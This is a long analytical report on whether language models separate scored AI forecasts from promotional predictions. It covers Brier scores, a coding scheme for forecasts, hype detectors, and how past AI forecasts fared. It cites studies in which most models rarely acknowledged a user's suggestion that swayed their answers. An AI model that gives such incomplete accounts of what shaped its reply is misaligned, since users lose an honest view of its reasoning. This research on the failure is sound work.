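# Do language models distinguish rigorous AI forecasts from promotional futurism?

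## Forecasts, promotion and how language models take in claims

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write answers to questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on them. When people ask these products about the future of AI, the models answer from what other people have written about it. Some of that writing consists of forecasts with dates and probabilities that somebody will later check, and some consists of sales copy, executives' predictions and confident dismissals. Users usually see a single answer and little of the material behind it, so they rely heavily on the model to tell these kinds of writing apart.

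Suppose a user asks when AI will do most office work, and the model has processed four documents on the subject. The first is an expert survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The researchers' combined answer was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The second is the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores people's predictions. Its median forecast puts US employment 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. The third is an interview with a chief executive. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would take over most tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months,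 as *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reported that February. The fourth is an imaginary but typical blog post in which an office software vendor warns that rival firms have already handed their paperwork to AI.

The forecasts disagree partly because they address different questions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when ordinary workplaces use it, and when it has measurable effects on society. Suleyman was talking about tasks, while Metaculus counts people in work. Even if AI could do most of an accountant's tasks, the accountant could still have a job, at least for a while. Wording alone can also move a date by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task,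 the even-odds year was 2116. They call the gap surprising, since occupations consist of tasks, and say they do not know what caused it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) matches the user's question more closely. It reports the views of a standing panel in April and May 2026. The panel considered an AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, whom researchers selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, said 2047. This definition is more demanding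 than "most office work", so the date for what the user asked about should be earlier.

### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

This report uses "rigorous forecast" to mean an *accountable forecast*, which is a dated prediction with a stated probability or range and terms for checking it, made by someone whose forecasts somebody scores. A *promotional claim* is a prediction that nobody can score, made by or for someone who gains if people believe it. Suleyman's prediction fits this definition because it has a date but no rule for what counts as "most" tasks, and because Microsoft operates Copilot, one of the most widely used AI work tools, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. The prediction could still be true and sincere. An *unaccountable prediction* is any confident prediction that nobody can score, or whose author nobody scores. This wider category includes a columnist's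 claim that no machine will ever replace a good accountant.

*Resolution* means settling a forecasting question by a rule set in advance. Metaculus resolves its questions about particular occupations using annual employment statistics from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and will keep to the 2025 categories even if the Bureau redraws them. The panel's question about office work has a looser rule, a majority vote of the panellists themselves. Suleyman's forecast has no rule, so in August 2027 a supporter could point to the contracts that AI drafts and a critic to the lawyers still in practice, with no agreed way to settle the dispute.

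A forecaster's *track record* is their scores on questions that have resolved. A common measure is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. Suppose two people had forecast whether AI would do most office work by the end of 2025, under some agreed measure. One said 90% and the other 30%, and it did not happen. Their scores are (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. If it had happened, their scores would have been 0.01 and 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

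Because the score squares the error, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes 30% and says 30% expects a score of 0.21, but would expect a worse score of 0.57 after saying 90% for effect. Exaggeration and excessive caution therefore both worsen the expected score, a penalty that doesn't apply to claims made in an interview or on a product page.

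*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. As Metaculus explains it, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should occur. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, and calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative. If half the events in a set happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't separated the likely events from the unlikely ones. The Brier score also rewards that separation.

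Nobody can score an AI forecast for 2050 soon enough to help today's user. Sarma and colleagues note that experts have no track record of predicting the arrival of human-level AI, and that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events. Metaculus gives a similar warning about its own labour forecasts, which cover longer periods than its usual questions.

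Accountability also doesn't guarantee accuracy over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to forecast the length of software task, measured in hours of human expert effort, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A language model that discounted every bold claim about AI would sometimes become less accurate.

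### Where predictions about AI come from

Expert surveys put the same questions to a large number of specialists, once or every few years. They show the spread of opinion in a field and how it changes. The 2047 date, for example, had been 2060 only a year earlier. The answers also depend on how the question is phrased. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the probability of a milestone by a given year, and the other half for the year in which it would reach a given probability. Respondents put even odds 34 years away under the first phrasing and 17 years away under the second. They gave dates and probabilities, but nobody scores them individually, so a survey falls a little short of an accountable forecast. Grace and colleagues also state that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

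*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel behind the 2050 estimate, in which 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make forecasts every month. Asking the same people repeatedly shows when they change their minds, and their near-term forecasts provide a track record before the long-term ones can be checked.

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets both combine many individual judgements, but their incentives differ. On Metaculus anyone can forecast, no one stakes money, and the headline figure is a median weighted towards recent forecasts. On markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as a rough probability. Sarma and colleagues warn that markets work poorly when a question ties up money for decades, and that traders with interests in AI companies may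 want to move the price. The number of forecasters also matters. The median answer to Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* is 9.75% for 2030, a precise-looking figure based on only 15 forecasters.

Some researchers forecast by extending measured trends instead of polling people. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on text-based job tasks from experienced workers. They project that by 2030 leading models will complete most such tasks with 88% to 97% success, if recent trends persist and the standard is "minimally sufficient quality". This projection is much closer to Suleyman's claims than to the survey results, but it depends on both conditions, and without them it would read much like an advertisement.

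A scenario is a detailed story of one way events could go. The best-known in this field is *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, which follows AI from its 2025 abilities to the automation of AI research. The group revises its forecasts separately, in posts such as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These posts are a better source for the group's current probabilities, because a scenario has to put events on particular dates whether or not the group considers those dates likely.

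Company statements include product pages, executives' posts and interviews. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examined the websites of six chatbots, the public remarks of prominent technology figures and coverage in the New York Times, and traced how companies and journalists together built up excitement about ChatGPT. Bareis defines hype as a social dynamic around a promise that is exaggerated and implausible. This definition works better for a history of the episode than for a user in 2026, who would already have to know which promises were implausible. That user can, however, check for motive and missing terms. Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as an implicit forecast, but they add that the biggest spenders are often the firms with the boldest timelines, so the spending is hardly independent confirmation.

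### Three routes into an answer

A language model can repeat predictions it picked up in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. Training on each passage of the Grace survey slightly adjusts the numbers that determine the model's output, rather than storing the survey as a document. Repeated statements usually affect those numbers more than rare ones. The process does not label predictions by whether they came true. The text also stops at some date, so a model whose text ends in 2025 has not been trained on Suleyman's interview.

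Developers then train the model further on sample answers and ratings of its replies. This later training shapes tone and opinion, including whether a reply names a year, how much it hedges, and whether it mentions that experts disagree. Two models with the same pretraining could therefore give the office-work user quite different replies. Later training can also change what a model discloses about its sources. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, took models' own responses and rewrote only a closing line about what each answer had relied on. Models trained on these examples reported their reliance far more accurately, with no clear loss in the accuracy of their answers.

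The remaining route is *retrieval*, in which software fetches documents when a question is asked and adds them to the model's input. Retrieval can supply a forecast from last week, but the model's judgement then depends partly on the search engine, since it can't weigh a panel report that the search didn't return. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) simulated the next step, in which the model reads a supplied claim. They asked 13 models questions with known numerical answers, recorded each reply, then told the model that a named news site gave a particular figure and asked again. The models' answers moved about as far for unreliable sites as for reliable ones. The questions covered trivia, public opinion and national statistics, so the experiment tests how supplied claims change learned beliefs, but not how models treat predictions.

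The routes also feed one another. GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did the primary drafting of the RAND review, and researchers directed, checked and revised it. According to the review's methods chapter, the survey question behind the 2047 date was about machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, as the review's summary correctly states. Whether a model or a person made the error is unknown, but a later model that trains on the chapter or retrieves it will get the right date paired with a less demanding milestone.

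### Recognising, using and telling

To distinguish forecasts from promotion, a model must recognise the better source, let that change its answer, and tell the reader which source is better. No published study appears to measure all three abilities on predictions about AI. The evidence comes from experiments that test some of these abilities, mostly with trivia or invented scenarios.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tests the first two abilities separately. In its scenarios, two observers disagree about a fact, such as a schedule or the location of an object, and the model receives a record of how often each observer's past reports proved correct. In separate requests, the researchers ask the model which observer has the better record and which version of the fact the evidence supports. They then exchange the two records, leaving all else unchanged, and measure how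 much the model's choice of answer shifts. In this *history swap*, the shift is 100 percentage points for a model that always chooses the answer of the observer with the better record, and zero for a model that ignores the records.

GPT-6 Sol identified the better record every time and shifted by the full 100 points. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, identified it 99.5% of the time but did not shift at all. Claude Opus 4.7 identified it 98.8% of the time and shifted by 33 points. These disputes have no official right answer, so a small shift is not an error in any single case. But a model could correctly explain why a scored panel deserves more trust than a software vendor and still give the vendor's date.

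A language model may also fail to tell the reader that its sources conflict. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave a small model pairs of documents with incompatible answers and instructed it to describe any conflict before answering. It mentioned the conflict in 35.3% of cases. In one example, the documents dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and 1989, and the model answered 1989 without mentioning 1996. The model has only 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), so the result is weak evidence about large commercial systems.

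Zhou and colleagues tested eleven large systems on a related failure. They put trivia questions to each model with and without a user's suggested answer, and counted the suggestion as influential when the model gave that answer with the suggestion present but rarely without it. Nine of the eleven acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. If the office worker writes "I've heard it will be 2027" and reads 2027 in the reply, the model may have reached that date independently or repeated the suggestion, and the reply will often give no reliable sign of which.

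## How to tell an accountable forecast from a promotional claim

To test whether a model separates forecasts from promotion, people must first sort some statements by hand, using a method that someone else could repeat. Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026) developed such a method for company promises in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*. They collected 5,066 forward-looking claims from 50 filings that companies made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before going public. For 1,000 of the claims, annotators recorded how directly later evidence could settle them. A promise to launch a named product in a named country by a given quarter is "directly verifiable". An aim to expand abroad is "indirectly verifiable", because a reader can look for signs of expansion but has no specific target to check. A promise to revolutionise sustainable living is "aspirational".

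The annotators then checked later filings. They did not treat silence as failure, and they could not mark a claim as undelivered before its deadline passed. Under these rules, only 3.1% of the claims counted as not delivered and 0.7% as reversed, while 29.7% remained indeterminate. The filings all contained letters from founders or chief executives, so these percentages can't be generalized to all company promises. They do suggest that it is hard to show that a loosely worded promise has failed.

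### Seven questions for two coders

A similar procedure can work for predictions about AI, with more attention to the speaker. Two coders work separately and don't look up what happened afterwards. They first check that the statement predicts something. Then they answer each question below with yes, partly or no, and copy out the words that justify the answer.

1. Is there a date? A prediction without one can never fail. The easiest way to fake a date is to keep moving it: someone who says "within 18 months" every year always has a live prediction. Coders should convert such phrases to calendar dates.
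2. Is there an event that a stranger could measure? Speakers can fake this with a word that stretches, or by controlling the yardstick. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance.
3. Is there a probability or a range? Without one, nobody can tell a guess from a firm belief. But a number on its own is cheap. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, put the probability that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. Nobody knows how to measure that event, so the number risks nothing.
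4. Is there a stated method? A method lets other people question the assumptions and repeat the work. A technical-looking model that nobody else has rerun offers less than it seems to, and Sarma and colleagues report that most influential AI forecasting models come from single teams, with little independent checking.
5. Is there a public record of the speaker's past forecasts? Credentials often stand in for one. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which could not distinguish the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts. A list of someone's successes is no substitute either, since it leaves out the misses.
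6. Is there a record of revisions? Good forecasters change their minds, and dated revisions show when. Someone can fake consistency by quietly editing an old page, or revise so often that one version is bound to be right. Scoring each version for the period in which it stood deals with the second trick.
7. Does the speaker gain if people believe the claim? Bareis argues that people who drive hype are mostly not lying, but are indifferent to whether their claims are true. A motive is therefore a reason to check the other six answers, not proof that the claim is false. Speakers can hide a motive by leaving an investment unmentioned. Almost everyone who publishes a prediction gains some attention, so coders should record money separately.

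A statement is an accountable forecast if it gives an event, a date, and a probability or range, and comes with a scored record. A statement that nobody could score is promotional if the speaker gains from it, and simply unaccountable otherwise. The method and revisions don't change the label, but they help a reader decide how much weight a forecast deserves.

The coders then need to measure how well they agree. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleadingly high when one answer is very common, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each coder finds a probability in 10% of statements, and the coders agree on 90% of all statements. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

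Kannan and colleagues' three annotators all agreed on the subject matter, such as finance or technology, of 91.2% of the passages that all three had marked, but this figure does not measure agreement about verifiability. Practice helps with harder judgements. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), annotators' agreement on a similar scale rose from 0.44 in their first practice round to 0.54 in their second and 0.72 by the end. Nobody has published an agreement figure for the seven questions above, and coders will probably need practice rounds for them too.

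It is not yet clear that a language model can replace the second coder. Kannan and colleagues gave eight models the claims and passages of later evidence, and the best model matched the human verdict on 44.1% of claims. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, and some ran with reasoning mode off, so larger systems may do better.

### Five statements coded

The table applies the questions to five real statements. Mustafa Suleyman's prediction about office work, the expert panel's 2050 median and the scenario *AI 2027* all appeared in the opening example. The fourth comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and said in May 2025 that AI could raise overall unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. The fifth is a dismissal by LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), who write in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that artificial intelligence as companies advertise it, "as a current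 or impending reality", does not exist.

| | Suleyman, office tasks | Amodei, unemployment | Panel median, 2050 | *AI 2027* | "Does not exist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes: February to August 2027 | Yes: May 2026 to May 2030 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measurable event | No: "most" tasks | Yes: unemployment rate | Partly: a vote of the panel | Partly | No |
| Probability or range | Partly: range of dates only | Partly: a range, but "could" | Yes | Not in the story | No |
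| Method | None given | None given | Yes | Yes, published separately | An argument about words |
| Past forecasts | None given | None given | Yes, short-range | Partly: public, many still open | None given |
| Revisions | None given | None given | Yes, repeated surveys | Yes, dated updates | None given |
| Gain | Microsoft sells AI tools | Anthropic sells AI models | Small for most panellists | Attention and influence | Scholarly attention |
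| Label | Promotional | Promotional as worded | Accountable, with a loose rule | Unaccountable as a story | Unaccountable, if a prediction |

Amodei's statement is the hardest to code. It gives a time window and a range that can be checked against official statistics, but the word "could" keeps it true whatever happens to unemployment. For the same reason, *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* uses a sentence about regenerative medicine, "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan", as an example with no verifiable content. A coder who reads "could" as "probably will" would choose a different label, so the safest rule is to take the words literally and record what is missing. If Amodei had added a probability, anyone could score the claim, and it would no longer be promotional even though Anthropic would gain just as much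 from it.

Some of the panelists behind the median had a commercial interest in AI. Of the 76 industry experts on the panel when it began, 20 worked for five leading AI companies. *AI 2027* shows why it helps to check for revisions. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 by the end of 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. The group has published further updates since, so someone who quotes the title as its current forecast may be quoting a view it no longer holds, or one it has returned to. The dismissal is mostly a claim about what a term means today, and only the word "impending" makes it a prediction.

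### Why tone is a poor guide

Coding by hand is slow, and promotional writing often sounds promotional, so a computer might be able to identify it from the wording. Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025) tested this in *Hype or not?*, using 550 sentences from grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Each contained one of eleven adjectives about novelty, such as "novel", "latest" or "revolutionary". Three researchers first decided whether the adjective implied a positive judgement. If it did, they marked it as hype when it was an exaggeration in itself, when the sentence would mean the same without it, when a word such as "truly" strengthened it, or when it stood beside another promotional adjective. In unclear cases they considered the tone of the whole sentence.

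Agreement between pairs of researchers, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.60 to 0.78, and they disagreed about 119 sentences. After they discussed these, kappa rose to between 0.94 and 0.98, and they discarded the 13 sentences they still couldn't settle. Because the higher figures came after discussion, a newcomer with the same guidelines might not agree with them as often. A fourth researcher, who hadn't seen the guidelines, matched the final labels on 82.4% of the test sentences. GPT-4o mini matched 83.3%, and BERT, a small language model that Batalo and colleagues trained on the other sentences, matched 86.1%. Answering "hype" every time would have scored 73.1%. The test set had only about 108 sentences, so BERT matched just four more labels than the fourth researcher did.

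So software can learn to spot this kind of wording about as well as an untrained reader, but it can't tell from the wording alone whether the praise is deserved. Under the guidelines, "revolutionary" counts as hype almost automatically, yet Batalo and colleagues point out that penicillin was revolutionary, and that only its later effects could show this. When someone predicts that an AI development will be revolutionary, the effects that would justify the word haven't happened yet.

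Simple word counts are even cruder. The promotional word list in *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation* (2026) contains "groundbreaking", but also "accurate", "systematic", "reproducible" and "rigorous", so a careful description of a forecasting method could be scored as promotional. The list also contains "largest", and Grace and colleagues open their abstract by calling their survey the largest of its kind. Normal usage also changes over time. According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), sensational wording in abstracts at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 1.10 to 1.69 words per 100 between 2015 and 2024, so a threshold that suited the older papers would flag many more of the recent ones.

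Bold wording can reflect strong results or just a bold style. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, found a way to separate the two in research papers. They gave a language model each paper's methods and results and had it write 30 abstracts in different voices, from cautious to visionary. A model then compared the real abstract with each rewrite and chose the one with the stronger claims. They used these choices to estimate a strength π for each abstract, where abstract A beats abstract B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B). Since all versions of a paper's abstract describe the same results, a high π reflects style.

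Across 8,485 papers, Qiu and colleagues found that the strength of the wording rose sharply after 2023, which they attribute largely to authors writing with language models. Tone may therefore reflect a writer's software more than their motives. The study's method also doesn't carry over to forecasts, because it holds results constant and a forecast has none until its date arrives.

Some promotion doesn't show in the tone. LaCroix and colleagues describe "glosslighting", in which a speaker uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense while the audience hears the everyday one. In technical papers, "reasoning" can mean that a model writes intermediate text before its answer. Someone who predicts that AI will "reason" by a certain year could later claim success in that sense, even though listeners had imagined something closer to human thought. LaCroix and colleagues argue from examples,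 without counting how often this happens, and stress that a speaker needn't intend to deceive. A coder can address the problem by writing the term's definition next to the predicted date.

Hype detectors also miss flat assertions that contain no praise, because they are designed to find praise. The first step of Batalo and colleagues' method excludes any adjective that doesn't express a positive judgement, so a columnist's flat assertion that AI will never replace a good accountant would pass as neutral prose.

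### Formal surveys have faults too

A survey can have dates, probabilities and a published method and still mislead. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents as a group gave AI even odds of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. This 69-year gap is unlikely to be an accident of one sample, because the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

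Both questions asked respondents to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt. But only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Those who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues raise these possibilities without settling on one.

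The later date, 2116, also depends on extrapolation. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years usually answered for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers. Probabilities beyond 50 years therefore come from the fitted curves, not directly from respondents. A software vendor could quote 2047 and a sceptic 2116, both correctly citing the same survey, so coders should copy the question along with the date.

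The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 2050 median, had a different problem, because its first report misstated what the experts had forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario. But it had asked the experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that an expected share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

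A panellist's best-scoring answer can differ widely from their real belief. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 20 = 34%. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the panellist's best answer is 34%, not 20%.

The institute asked the awkward question because no official statistic will show in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", but forecasts can be scored against a vote of the panel. After the criticism, it changed the report to state that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it can't correct the answers of people who misread the question, as at least one superforecaster admitted doing. The mistake affected one question out of 18, and the institute argued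 that its main findings didn't depend on it.

Bouchard thinks even the panel's "slow" scenario is much too fast, and has put the chance of AI reaching it by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%. That scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Unlike most dismissals of AI, this forecast specifies an event, a date and a probability, so somebody could score it in 2031.

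## Which predictions about AI came true

Judging whether a language model gives its sources the right weight requires a record of who predicted what about AI and what then happened. Forecasters have compared enough of their predictions with events to provide part of that record. Whether accountable forecasts or executives' claims came closer depended on the subject of the prediction, though the forecasts were often too low and the executives often expected developments too soon.

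### Tournaments and forecasting platforms

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject specialists made predictions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.

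| Result that occurred | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, these group probabilities give the specialists a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. However, all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

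The participants expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen from renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and specialists' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which such formulas predict well.

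Metaculus has a longer record on AI. In 2023, it reviewed 64 resolved yes-or-no AI questions and found a Brier score of 0.207 for its community forecast and 0.182 for a version that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Both are only slightly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 29% on every question would expect about the same score as the community, since 0.29 × 0.71 ≈ 0.206. A mediocre score can therefore reflect hard questions as well as poor judgement.

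Metaculus also reviewed 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. It scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores of every possible question of the form "will the answer be at most x?". The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the allowed range.

Those scores measure accuracy but don't show whether forecasters expected too much or too little. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) looked for such a bias in 69 resolved questions from a tournament with cash prizes. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were also slightly high, though chance could explain the difference.

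Prieto's results are consistent with AI doing surprisingly well on clearly defined tests while its practical effects lag behind. But Prieto doubts that all the measures were relevant. One tracked the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so neither analysis covers the fast progress of 2025 and 2026.

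### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its followers to make forecasts about AI for 2025. The 421 people who took part came mostly through X and the site's newsletter. They were fairly junior and expected unusually fast progress, with half predicting that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results. The first five rows of the table below are benchmarks.

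| Question | Level at the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
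| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These are good forecasts by the standards of the 2022 tournament, but many of the forecasters could use results announced while the survey was open. OpenAI reported that its o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their predictions after that announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The OSWorld forecast also looks less accurate than it did at first. Epoch AI called it fairly close when the recorded result was 66.3%, and later corrected the result to 72.6%.

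The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion included an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the real level at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the corrected base, but it grew about 4.8 times. Respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about technology, partly because some expected AI to disrupt the job market and cause alarm.

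Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later, so their scores on one year of forecasts didn't show which group had the better long-term view.

LEAP, the expert panel behind the 2050 estimate, has more senior members but did worse on some of the same subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published a general accuracy report on LEAP, so the evidence comes from individual questions. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, the institute noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

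That score came from a test of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while earlier models had solved three between them. The 2026 forecast was still too low, but the jump doesn't mean that AI had made five years of general progress in a few weeks.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared more of LEAP's forecasts with what happened. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, and joined the panel that August. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On this benchmark, the AI Digest's self-selected readers did much better than LEAP's panel, which included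 leading specialists.

Forecasts of AI's commercial use were also too low, though not always by much. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, though Todd still expects the result to fall within the forecast's range. Most forecasters correctly expected no large changes to GDP or employment by now.

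### Unsolved mathematics

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would reach a series of milestones. Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054 for solving a major unsolved math problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

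A median estimate of 2054 puts half of the probability before that year, so it doesn't rule out 2026. But few people with that median would have put much of that half in the first two years.

LEAP's members were less far off. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts the related question of how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help a human mathematician solve one. They put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Bazir in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at only 7%, having expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

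In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict such progress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". On this question, a model that gave more weight to the survey than to Schmidt, or more to Marcus than to either, would have been badly wrong.

### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

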